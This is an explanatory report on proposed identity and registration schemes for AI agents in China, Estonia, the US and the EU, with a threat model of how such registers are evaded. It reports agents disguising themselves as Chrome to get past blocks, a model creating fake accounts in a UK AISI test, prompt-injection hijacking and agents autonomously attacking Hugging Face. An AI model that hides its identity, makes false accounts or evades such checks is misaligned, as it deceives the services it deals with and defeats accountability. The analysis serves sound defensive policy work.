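Drake's proposal aims to make agent identities scarce as well as hard to copy. In its two strongest tiers, each identity needs its own physical device, which can be a security chip built into a computer or a separate smart card or security token. A central index prevents the same device from being used for a second identity. The next two tiers use keys in a phone's or computer's secure enclave, or keys that a cloud provider protects. These keys can be hard to steal, but one machine may be able to produce many of them. The lowest tier accepts ordinary software keys.

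Agents in data centres often run on virtual machines, which would generally put them in the cloud tier. For that tier, Drake does not claim scarcity against the company that runs the machines, so the strongest guarantee may be unavailable to many of the agents that shops and banks deal with.

Drake's claims have become more modest over 2026. In April Drake wrote that needing a separate device for each identity would make large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible". In the October version, Drake claims physical scarcity only for the top two tiers and no longer relies on a fixed ratio of identities to devices. Drake also warns that a dishonest registrar could label software keys as hardware keys without the central index detecting it. A shop would therefore have to judge the registrar, much as a port has to judge the authority behind a ship's certificate.

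The identifiers are permanent and consist of 20 random letters from a set of 19 consonants. There are

19^20 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

possible combinations, or slightly fewer once the system rejects those with obvious patterns. The letters contain no information about the registrar, so an agent can change registrars and keep its identifier, whereas a ship's radio number has to change with its flag.

No registrar can delete an identity, and an agent whose registrar loses its accreditation can move to another. This protects agents from arbitrary removal, but it also means registrars can't use removal as a sanction, as ship registrars can. Drake leaves relying parties to decide which agents to refuse. A permanent identifier at least makes it harder for an agent to escape a bad record, if the relying party insists on seeing the identifier.

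The proposal is far from being a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and this one has no formal standing there and expires in April 2027. Its intended status has changed from a proposed standard to an experiment. Drake runs the trial registrar and both services listed as accepting its credentials, so there is little evidence yet that independent shops or banks would use it.

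### Replacing the signature algorithms

All five technologies depend on signatures that an attacker can't forge. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge the most common kinds, so in 2024 NIST published standards for new kinds designed to resist quantum attacks.

An agent's identifier should not depend permanently on one key or algorithm. In Drake's proposal, an agent can add a new key to its existing identity and then retire the old one, keeping its identifier and history. Lin and colleagues' identifiers are harder to preserve because each one is a cryptographic fingerprint, so replacing the method that produced it would change the identifier.

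Hardware is slower to replace than software. Drake's strongest tier currently accepts only security chips with a manufacturer-certified RSA-2048 key, and Drake does not claim that today's algorithms would resist a quantum computer. Moving to a new algorithm could mean buying new chips, and the agent needs to enrol the new chip while it can still prove its identity with the old one.

Shops would probably have to accept both old and new signatures for a while, as ships would if AIS messages were ever signed. During that time, an attacker who could forge the old kind would use that. Each issuer therefore needs to set a date after which it stops vouching for old keys, and each shop has to enforce that date.

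Breaking a signature algorithm also makes old signed records much weaker evidence. Suppose a customer denies having authorised the laptop purchase and the case reaches court three years later. If anyone can forge that type of signature by then, the shop would need evidence that the order existed before the algorithm was broken, such as a dated copy held by someone independent.

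## Registers of AI agents in law and standards

All the checks in the laptop purchase depend on an issuer that the shop has decided to trust. For ships and aircraft, that issuer is a national registrar. China, Estonia and the United States are working on registers or identity standards for AI agents, and the European Union has a superficially similar database of AI systems. As of early December 2026, none of these schemes requires anyone to register a running agent.

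The table compares them by who registers, what the entry contains, who checks it, and what happens to an agent without one.

| | Who registers | What the entry contains | Who checks it | Without an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: GB/Z 185-2026 | Nobody has to yet | Identity code, account, credentials, description of abilities | A registration service provider | Agents that follow the standards should not deal with it |
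| Estonia: agent code bill | Individuals who want to, one agent each | A code that links the agent to a person | Unclear | No penalty announced |
| United States: NIST project | Nobody | Each organisation's own records | The organisation itself | The organisation can refuse access to its systems |
| European Union: AI Act database | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Provider, system, purpose, status | Mostly the provider | Possible fine |

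### China's identity codes

China has the most complete design. On 26 June 2026 its national standards body announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how AI agents should connect with one another. The "Z" means they are guidance, so companies don't have to follow them. More than 70 companies helped write the series, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). The ministry says that agents from different companies have no common way to identify themselves, describe what they can do or find one another, and it considers the existing international protocols inadequate for this.

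Two of the seven documents cover identity. Suppose a travel company wants its booking agent to deal with hotels' agents. The company applies to an identity registration service provider. If the agent passes verification, the provider opens an account for it, assigns it a code and issues credentials. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

Before the booking agent can ask for a room, it and the hotel's agent must authenticate each other. The hotel's system then uses the credentials and the result of the check to decide what the booking agent may do. Mutual authentication goes further than AIS or ADS-B, which let a ship or aircraft announce its identity without proving it. It also protects the customer's agent from fake hotels as well as the hotel from fake customers.

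The other documents cover the overall architecture, agents' descriptions of their abilities, and how agents find one another, interact and use outside tools. The register is therefore partly a trade directory. A company might register its agent so that customers can find it, which is a better incentive than most shipowners have. But unless somebody tests the agent, a description of its abilities is closer to an advertisement than to a surveyor's report.

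The ministry promises that no two agents will share a code, but this doesn't settle whether one agent may hold several codes or what counts as one agent. A code could refer to a company's booking service, which may handle thousands of conversations at once, or to each of those conversations. The life cycle suggests that it refers to the service, because nobody would verify, suspend and reactivate something that exists for a few seconds. If so, a hotel could use the code to find the responsible company, but would need the company's records to find out which conversation went wrong.

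*AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the state broadcaster described the aim as a unified identity framework for all AI agents. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, the standards body plans to recruit organisations to test the identity code standards, gather feedback and then make the standards mandatory. It has not given a date, and it calls its approach "agile", meaning that it publishes guidance first to build agreement and writes the binding rules later. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards on behalf of European standards organisations, warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a Chinese-style identifier.

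The plan matters more than the present documents, because a relying party can infer little about an agent that lacks a voluntary code. The ministry's July explanation does not give the number of codes issued, so it offers no evidence of how widely companies use the scheme.

### Estonia's agent code

A person who wants an AI assistant to file a form or pay a bill may have to hand over a login that also gives access to everything else. To address this, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan on 17 June 2026 for "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person, company or organisation with limited powers. An agent might be able to view data but not change it, or to draw up payments up to a fixed amount. The Government of Estonia's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), also called for a record that others could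 verify and audit.

Gizmodo noted that the announcement gave no start date and no means of enforcement. It was also unclear whether the rules would cover agents that Estonians use, agents that Estonian companies build, or any agent that handles Estonian data.

Estonians already have digital identities and can authorise someone else to act for them online. The code would extend that arrangement to software without making the software a legal person. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, therefore argued in a personal essay, *Built for Delegation* (2026), that the plan is modest. He rejected the claim in some foreign headlines that AI bots would get legal rights.

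By autumn the plan had narrowed further. The original version let people and companies register agents, and one person could register several. Under the draft law, only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). A shared register would link each code to a person so authorities could look up whom an agent was acting for.

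Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so a limit of one agent each would keep the register to roughly that size. This is comparable to the American drone register, which has 870,000 entries. The limit also avoids the question of how to number an agent's copies and sub-agents. But it is awkward for anyone who uses one assistant for travel and another for bookkeeping. It also leaves out companies, which were part of the June announcement and probably run more agents than private citizens do.

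*Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that other public bodies had 12 days to respond to the draft law and that practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had already criticised it by 19 October. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve it by the deadline.

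The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and potentially dangerous if adopted unchanged.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. Like a number plate, the code leads to a name in the register but doesn't prove that the right agent is presenting it. Ansper said an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to the national ID card or its mobile equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Estonia's data protection regulator raised a related doubt about what a register entry could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication.

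Ansper also warned that agents could lower the security of the whole system. If a person's ID card is hard to misuse but their agent has weaker protection and broad authority, whoever gets control of the agent doesn't need the card. Because the danger depends on both weak protection and broad authority, limiting an agent's powers would reduce it even before authentication improved. The June announcement had promised such limits.

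The economy and industry minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own. Her reply answers the worry about legal personhood but hardly addresses Ansper's objection. Ansper thought the draft lacked reliable evidence of whether a person or a machine is acting, which a service needs to tell them apart.

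Missing signals are also a problem for the minister's aim. A service that receives a code it can authenticate learns that an agent is acting. Without a code, the service has little way to tell whether a person is at the keyboard or an agent is using that person's ordinary login, as Perplexity's assistant did on Amazon. A customer who later says "my agent did that, not me" would be hard to contradict from the register. The code would be more informative if services could detect agents by other means, or if most agents had codes and used them.

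Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026), and it needs parliament's approval to become law. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reported that supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt. The government's stated aim now includes making agents' actions safe, controllable and traceable to a person. A register can help with tracing, but safety and control depend mostly on what the services an agent uses will let it do.

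### The receiving end in Estonia

RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate €1 million Estonian programme, run by the state's information system authority from May 2026 to April 2028, on how public services should check whom an agent represents and what it may do. It separates three permissions that a single login tends to combine, so that having one doesn't imply having the next: reading information, taking an action such as submitting an application, and getting as far as the point where a person has to approve or sign.

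An agent helping someone apply for a building permit could collect property records and fill in the form, but the service might still require the owner to sign it. An agent that misread the owner's instructions, or followed somebody else's, would then produce a bad draft rather than a binding application. The service can enforce this rule whether or not the agent behaves properly.

*Kratt Nation*, a paper by an Estonian working group, similarly argues that an agent's limits belong in the systems that receive its actions, according to ComplexDiscovery. This seems right for public services, where the government controls the receiving system. It is harder to apply to a shop or a foreign bank, which would need a way to learn the owner's limits and a reason to respect them.

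RIA plans to test a complete service with agents and find out where people still need to intervene. But the project runs until April 2028. If parliament passes the bill quickly, Estonians may be able to register agents well before most public services are ready to use the codes.

### NIST's project on agents inside organisations

The United States has no register of AI agents, and NIST isn't proposing one. NIST's concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, describes a planned demonstration of how existing identity standards could work for agents inside an organisation. Its examples are agents that help staff with calendars and documents, respond to security alerts, or write and deploy software.

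Identity is easier to manage inside an organisation because the registrar and the relying party are the same. A company can give a new employee an account and remove it when the employee leaves, and no outsider has to trust the company's records. NIST is considering SCIM, a standard for automatically creating, updating and revoking identities across many systems. A company can immediately refuse access to an agent that isn't in its records, which is more control than any port or coastguard has over a ship.

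The arrangement works only within a single company, because another company would have to decide whether to trust those records. Booth and colleagues mention agents that deal with the public or belong to individuals only as possible later work. That order is sensible for an engineering project, since solving the easier problem first may produce tools for the harder one.

The paper leaves several questions open, including whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether the identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The comment period ended on 2 April 2026. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session. Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, was due to explain at the session how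 the responses had shaped the planned demonstration. The final product should be a voluntary practice guide based on a system that NIST builds in its laboratory from commercial products.

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said that the US government also had no unified way to establish and control the identity of an autonomous program across its own agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that security specialists have tried for years to give each user and device as little access as possible, but an agent that works independently needs a lot of access to be useful. Cossa thinks agencies can reconcile the two only if they start from a common identity system. His office planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn.

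That would be a harder test than NIST's first project, because several agencies would have to accept one another's agents. But the agencies all belong to one government, which can order them to use the same system.

### The EU's database of AI systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the only compulsory registration in the table, but the requirement applies to AI systems, not running agents. Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider must generally enter it in an EU database. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. The entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's name and purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in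 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

Suppose a company sells 2,000 employers a program that ranks job applicants. The database would have one entry from the company, plus others from any public authorities among those employers. An applicant could look up who made the program and what it was for, but not which copy ranked the application or what instructions the employer had given it. In aviation, the nearest equivalent is the type certificate, which covers a design rather than one aircraft.

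China's internet regulator keeps similar records of certain recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. These records also describe a company's service rather than an individual agent.

Under the EU AI Act, providers supply the registration information themselves, and for most kinds of high-risk system they also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. National authorities can investigate afterwards. A provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large fine can deter providers because they are usually established companies with products to sell in Europe. It would be a weaker deterrent to an anonymous person running an agent from a rented server.

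The database would also leave out most of the agents that worry shops and banks. An assistant that buys coffee or compares savings accounts isn't high-risk under the Act merely because it acts on its own. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, and a general assistant has no single purpose. It could book a flight and then sort job applications, and only the second task looks like one of the Act's high-risk uses.

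### Proposals for legal registration

Lawyers have proposed registers that would tie an agent more closely to someone a court can reach. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that today's technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that somebody gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. For example, a junior employee might give an agent a valid token to negotiate a contract that the employee had no power to sign.

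One proposal is for an independent registry that would list AI systems and data as legal objects, each attached to at least one identified person or company. Each entry would come with contracts and rules that software can evaluate, and the system would check an agent's action against them when the agent attempted it. Revoking an agent's authority should also stop further actions under that authority. The A-corp proposal would register a company rather than the AI system itself.

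Much would depend on how well software can apply the law. Software can easily check a spending limit, but even judges disagree, after days of evidence, about whether a party negotiated in good faith. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and a formal threat model and empirical tests as open questions. So far they have argued for a legal register and sketched one, but it has no record of use to compare with a ship register's.

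The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed registration in tiers, with different requirements for different classes of agent. American aviation rules already work this way. A recreational drone of 250 grams or less needs no registration, while an airliner must meet many requirements beyond registration. Weight is a convenient dividing line because it is easy to check and rarely changes. Agents have no equally simple measure. They could be classed by how much they may spend or by their access to sensitive records, but an owner can change either in seconds. The registrar would have to learn of the change, or anyone relying on the register would have to check the agent's current powers as well as its entry.

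## Threats that a register of AI agents must withstand

Security engineers judge a scheme against a threat model, which sets out who might try to defeat it, what they can do, and what the scheme must still guarantee under attack. The IMO approved its guidelines on ship registration in 2026, long after owners had begun using false flags. Designers of a register for AI agents can plan for threats earlier, because officials and researchers have already described most of them.

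Designers of a register can reasonably assume that an adversary can run any software on their own computer, start as many copies of an agent as they can pay for, and apply to any registrar that will take them, but can't forge a digital signature without the key. A valid identifier should lead to somebody who can answer for the agent, and nobody else should be able to use it for long. An innocent holder should be able to show that an act wasn't theirs. The register doesn't have to prevent every harmful act, just as a number plate doesn't prevent speeding.

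### Four adversaries

Careless operators cause problems without meaning to. Chan and colleagues imagine a user running many agents in the background, one of which malfunctions and starts spamming discussion sites. The Army battalion whose helicopters had stopped broadcasting ADS-B was similarly careless. Such operators usually cooperate once somebody reaches them, so the register may only need to supply a correct contact address.

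A principal who wants to hide is harder to deal with, because they control the agent, its keys and the information on the application form. They can pass every signature check and have no wish to help an investigator. The owner of a shadow fleet tanker is in the same position.

An outsider who steals or imitates an identity does not control the registration or, at first, the agent. The registered principal is then a victim and has good reason to help, but may be the last to find out.

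An agent may also misrepresent itself without being told to. Ship registers don't face this threat, because a ship can't change its own name. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model made fake accounts. An honest principal may not know which identities such an agent has used. An Estonian working group recommends limits in the systems that receive an agent's requests, which are useful here because they apply whatever the agent does.

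### How many agents identify themselves

The simplest way to evade a register is to present no identifier, as a ship does when it switches off its AIS transponder. Many agents already present no identifier that a website could rely on.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only seven had a published, stable name and range of internet addresses by which a website could recognise them. Six used a label like that of Google's Chrome browser and connected from addresses like those of ordinary internet customers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation of whether the agent tells people by default that it is an AI.

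These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers. The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved, so an agent with no documented policy may still identify itself. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also leaves out small and obscure agents, whose operators may have less reason to identify them.

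Some of the silence is probably due to carelessness or unclear responsibility between companies. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customers who deploy their agents, and a customer may assume that the platform has handled it. In other cases, the silence is a selling point. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use, a company whose agent operates websites, advertises that the agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

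Agents built into a browser are especially hard to recognise. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that they act as the user, clicking the same links and filling in the same forms, so they work whether or not the site wants them. *State of the AI Bots*, a report by TollBit, which helps publishers deal with AI traffic, says that requests from Perplexity's Comet browser appear to come from the user's own computer. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, so its requests carry Chrome's label. That label is therefore weak evidence of intent to deceive.

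Chan and colleagues suggest that services restrict agents without an ID instead of excluding them. A website could limit how fast unidentified visitors may send requests, which would slow down a program but hardly affect a person. It could also require an ID from any visitor that fails a test meant to tell humans from machines. They call such tests an interim measure because software keeps getting better at passing them. Limiting the rate of requests wouldn't stop an agent from making a single large payment, so Chan and colleagues suggest requiring an ID for such payments.

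Nobody has measured how much of the web's undeclared traffic comes from agents. Akamai, which sells protection against bots, reports that evasive scrapers generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. But scrapers only collect content and may not use AI.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

It can be hard to establish who sent undeclared traffic, even after someone notices it. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, accused Perplexity of hiding some of its crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages for it. Cloudflare reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) that customers who had blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers found that Perplexity could still access their content.

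Cloudflare tested the complaint by creating several new websites that no search engine had indexed. It used each site's robots.txt file, which states which programs may visit, to disallow all of them. It also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked the declared crawler, another crawler visited from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list and identified itself as Chrome.

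When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's crawler read the file and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no other crawler follow it. This comparison makes the accusation more convincing, because the test doesn't flag every company.

Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day from Perplexity and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones. On those figures, about 11 to 23 per cent of Perplexity's requests were undeclared. Cloudflare recognised them from traffic patterns, perhaps the web's closest equivalent to radar. Like radar, these patterns are better evidence that something is present than of who operates it.

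Perplexity disputed exactly that point. It said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a separate browser service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. If so, Cloudflare's lowest figure was more than 60 times too high:

3,000,000 / 45,000 ≈ 67

Perplexity may be right about the volume of requests, but this doesn't explain the test. A few requests would have been enough to read the new websites, and Perplexity admits using BrowserBase for some requests. It also said that its visits answered users' questions and were not secret scraping, but it could have identified itself even if the visits were legitimate. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cloudflare, for example, sells tools for blocking AI crawlers.

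Signatures would have settled only part of the dispute, because they could prove that Perplexity sent the signed requests but not that it sent no others.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared crawler on its customers' sites. In effect, a private registrar had both investigated the complaint and struck off the entry.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

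Amazon's complaint about Perplexity's assistant, Comet, also began with a missing identifier. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) says that Amazon noticed Comet in its shop in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked Comet. Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got round the block, and that Perplexity disguised Comet as Chrome.

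Comet is built on Chromium, which could explain its original label but not a change made in response to a block. In a footnote to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) notes that whether Perplexity knowingly made such a change is still in dispute.

Perplexity defended the lack of an identifier on principle, writing that a customer's assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" (quoted in Shopifreaks, *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser*). It also accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

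A shop that sees only a customer's login can't tell the customer from an AI assistant that has malfunctioned or been hijacked. It also can't warn the assistant's developer about a fault if it doesn't know which assistant it is dealing with. Still, the view that a login is enough has some merit, because the customer is a real person who can be charged for the order, and because Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025, might use identification to keep out rivals.

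Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when its assistant Comet was shopping for somebody, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026 a district judge, who had called it a close case, ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts. The appeals court suspended the order and then set it aside on 4 August, treating the assistant as the customer's tool.

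The judges also worried that if Perplexity had broken the anti-hacking law, as Amazon argued, customers who used Comet might be criminally liable for helping. They found Amazon's evidence of a security risk limited. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

The court left open whether Perplexity is liable for its assistant's actions under other laws. The Software & Information Industry Association, which backed Amazon's request for a rehearing, complained that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, MediaPost reported. The case has gone back to the district court, and the injunction is no longer in force.

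A tanker that switches off AIS without good reason breaks an international safety rule, whereas Comet has so far, at most, broken a shop's terms of service.

### Imitation, stolen keys and hijacking

An outsider can claim an agent's identifier, as the Subblic claimed the identity of the Hai Zhou 168. The published defence is to sign each message, but it works only if agents sign and websites require signatures. Only one of the 30 agents in the index signs its messages, so few websites could realistically require this. For the seven agents that had published an address range, websites can check whether a message comes from within it, though this is a weaker check.

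Someone with a stolen key can produce valid signatures, much as a tanker might carry another ship's genuine certificate. Hardware-bound keys are harder to copy, and the issuer can revoke a key once somebody reports the theft. Chan and colleagues add that everyone who can see an ID should be able to see when it has been compromised. Otherwise each shop has to discover the problem for itself.

What remains is the time before anyone notices. Suppose a company discovers a theft after three days and its access tokens last ten minutes. If the thief can use the key to obtain new tokens until the issuer revokes it, the longest period of misuse is

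3 × 24 × 60 + 10 = 4,330 minutes

Halving a token's lifetime would shorten the thief's access by five minutes, while noticing the theft a day sooner would shorten it by 1,440 minutes. Token lifetimes are easier to specify in a standard, but an alert when the agent does something unusual would help the company far more.

When an attacker hijacks an agent, the agent keeps its key but uses it differently. The nearest counterpart for ships and aircraft is interference with satellite navigation, which makes an honest crew broadcast a false position. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. Researchers had documented weaknesses to prompt injection in two of the five browser agents. These counts don't measure how often attackers succeed, and well-known agents attract more scrutiny.

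An identifier can help to stop a hijacked agent, though it can't prevent the hijacking. In Chan and colleagues' example, several websites report the same ID to the deployer, which investigates the agent and shuts it down. Without a shared identifier, each website could block the agent only from its own service. The weakness of this approach is that the deployer may not respond to the reports.

### Lending an identity

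A principal can also let someone else use a genuine identifier, as the registered owner of the Hai Zhou 168 may have done for the Subblic. Because the principal agrees, there is no theft to report, and every signature is valid.

Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could permanently damage the ID's reputation. That risk should deter a business that has used the same identifier for years, but it won't deter someone who registered last week and can register again.

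They also point out that the holder doesn't have to lend the ID. An agent with a good record can buy something and its principal can pass it on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Neither the register nor the shop can easily track the goods after the sale.

Something close to lending has already happened with ordinary accounts. According to Kaba, in November 2024 Perplexity was placing its customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon could identify the account but not the person who wanted the goods, and it said customers risked having trouble returning them. Perplexity agreed to stop. It had offered the service openly, under the name "Buy with Pro", and the customers may not have cared whose account it was.

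The most direct remedy is to make the holder responsible for whatever a borrower does. Under the A-corp proposal, a company would be responsible for every act under its certificate.

### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that appear to be independent. A shipowner who puts each tanker in a separate company can create much the same impression, although owners usually do this to limit liability.

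The attack undermines any rule that applies to each agent separately. If a website allows every registered agent 100 requests an hour, a party with 500 identities can send

500 × 100 = 50,000

requests an hour without any agent breaking the rule. A bad reputation also matters less to someone with 499 other names.

Most published defences make identities scarce or expensive. The strongest tiers of Drake's proposal require a separate device for each identity, Estonia's draft law would allow one agent per person, and the A-corp proposal relies partly on the cost of registration. If a device costs £20, 500 identities would cost £10,000, which might ruin a spammer but would hardly deter someone planning a £1 million fraud. Honest companies that need hundreds of agents would also have to pay any price high enough to stop the fraud.

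A cap of one agent per person makes borrowed and stolen identities more valuable, because someone who wants 500 agents needs 499 other people's identities.

It may be better to let a company register as many agents as it likes, with the register showing that they all belong to it. The website could then apply its limit of 100 requests to the company as a whole. This works against careless operators and most businesses, but a principal who wants to hide can use shell companies, and the registrar then has to find out who owns them.

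People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, so a strict ID requirement could lock them out of services. Chan and colleagues therefore propose something like Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of website certificates. This would improve access, but an automatic service that doesn't check who is applying would also make large numbers of identities easy to get. A register could offer such IDs for low-risk uses and require more for payments.

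### Bad registrars and lenient countries

A corrupt registrar can issue a valid credential to anyone who pays, and a lax one can issue credentials to the wrong applicants by mistake. The closest maritime case is the network that the US Treasury accuses of selling flags after governments had withdrawn its authority. Neither AgentDID nor Drake's proposal rules out corrupt or lax registrars. Relying parties can keep a list of registrars they trust and drop any that fail an audit. But dropping a registrar also cuts off its honest customers, so credentials issued before the audit remain a problem.

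A principal might instead choose a country whose registrar is honest but asks few questions, as some shipowners choose a flag of convenience. There is no evidence yet that anyone has done this with agents, and principals have little reason to, since no country requires registration of running agents.

Staufer and colleagues found that companies incorporated in the United States had developed 21 of the 30 agents, and Chinese companies five. The US and Chinese governments could therefore set rules for most of the prominent developers. They would have much less control over principals, who can be anywhere, or over people who run agents themselves.

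Unlike ports, shops have no treaty obligation to accept a lax registrar's entries. A shop can turn away every agent from a registrar it distrusts, if it is willing to lose the sales.

### Which defence each threat needs

Signatures directly address only one of the eight threats, an outsider claiming another agent's identifier. Countering Sybil attacks and bad registrars mainly requires checks at registration, including checks on the registrars. Somebody outside the scheme has to impose a consequence when an agent presents no identifier, or when its principal lends one or registers in a lenient country. Defense against stolen keys and hijacking depends most on how quickly somebody notices.

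| Threat | Signature | Check at registration | Consequence outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | Nothing to check | Doesn't help | Services limit or refuse the agent |
| Another agent's identifier | Stops it, if services reject unsigned claims | Confirms who holds the key | Prosecution, if anyone finds the impostor |
| Lent identifier | Valid | Helps little | The holder pays for the borrower's acts |
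| Stolen key | Valid until revoked | Helps little | Banks and shops block unusual activity |
| Hijacked agent | Valid | Helps little | Banks and shops enforce spending limits |
| Sybil attack | Valid for every identity | Finds the common owner | Services apply limits to the owner |
| Corrupt or lax registrar | Valid | Auditors check the registrar | Services stop accepting its entries |
| Lenient country | Valid | Only as strict as local law | Services demand further proof |

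So far, private companies have imposed most of the consequences for agents. Cloudflare could block what it believed to be Perplexity's hidden crawler as soon as it identified the pattern, whereas Amazon was without an injunction after ten months of litigation. The drawback is that Cloudflare acted on its own view of who had sent the requests, and Perplexity had no neutral body to appeal to.

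## The case for and against compulsory registration

The argument for making people register their AI agents, which no country yet does, has four premises:

1. Registration makes the operators of ships and aircraft answerable for what they do.
2. AI agents create the same need for somebody to answer.
3. The conditions that make registration work for ships and aircraft can exist for agents too.
4. The benefits of registering agents exceed the costs.

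Therefore, governments should make people register their agents.

Blycha and colleagues come close to defending the full case for compulsory registration. They treat registration as a condition of taking part in the economy, and they expect "broad economic instability" if legal controls lag behind commercial use while unregistered agents become able to copy themselves. Most others who want agents to carry identifiers reach a weaker conclusion.

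### Does registration make operators answerable?

The first premise is true of most operators but often fails for those with something to hide. A registered owner may be a company with no other assets, and a shipowner refused registration by one country can apply to another. In the Smyrtos case, the person facing trial is the captain.

Hiding ownership has become easier in the United States. A 2021 law made many companies tell the Treasury who ultimately owned them. Daleo (2026) reports in *U.S. Aircraft LLCs Get Relief From Federal Reporting Requirements* that a rule exempting domestic companies, including those that own aircraft, took effect on 14 August 2026. The Treasury is also due to delete the information it holds on US individuals. When GAO reviewed the FAA's progress in May 2025, the FAA had not acted on GAO's advice to record ultimate owners, so an investigator may find that neither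 the Treasury nor the FAA can name the person behind an aircraft. Many owners have harmless reasons for hiding their ownership. NBAA (2025), the business aviation association, mentions companies and trusts as a way to shield personal details.

The claim that registration makes operators answerable is easier to defend when the registrar checks applicants and operators need something from the people who consult the register.

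Compulsory registration can be useful even when somebody evades it. Every ship on the high seas is supposed to have a flag, so a navy that finds one without a flag has grounds to board it. If registration were voluntary, a missing entry would mean little. This is probably the best reason to compel registration instead of encouraging it, but it depends on most honest operators complying. When only about 40 per cent of US drone registrations listed Remote ID equipment, a missing signal was weak evidence of wrongdoing.

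### Do AI agents create the same need?

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that victims need a way to trace an agent's act to a legal person. Observers can monitor agents, reputations can warn people about them, and controls can block some harm in advance. None of this compensates a victim, because one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant".

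In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note that the agents were eventually traced to OpenAI, but expect later attacks to be harder to attribute if an operator hides their involvement or an agent has no human principal. The attack is weaker support for registration than it may seem, since the agents were traced without a register, though a register might have made this quicker. If an agent had no principal, a register could not identify one and could only help others to refuse the agent.

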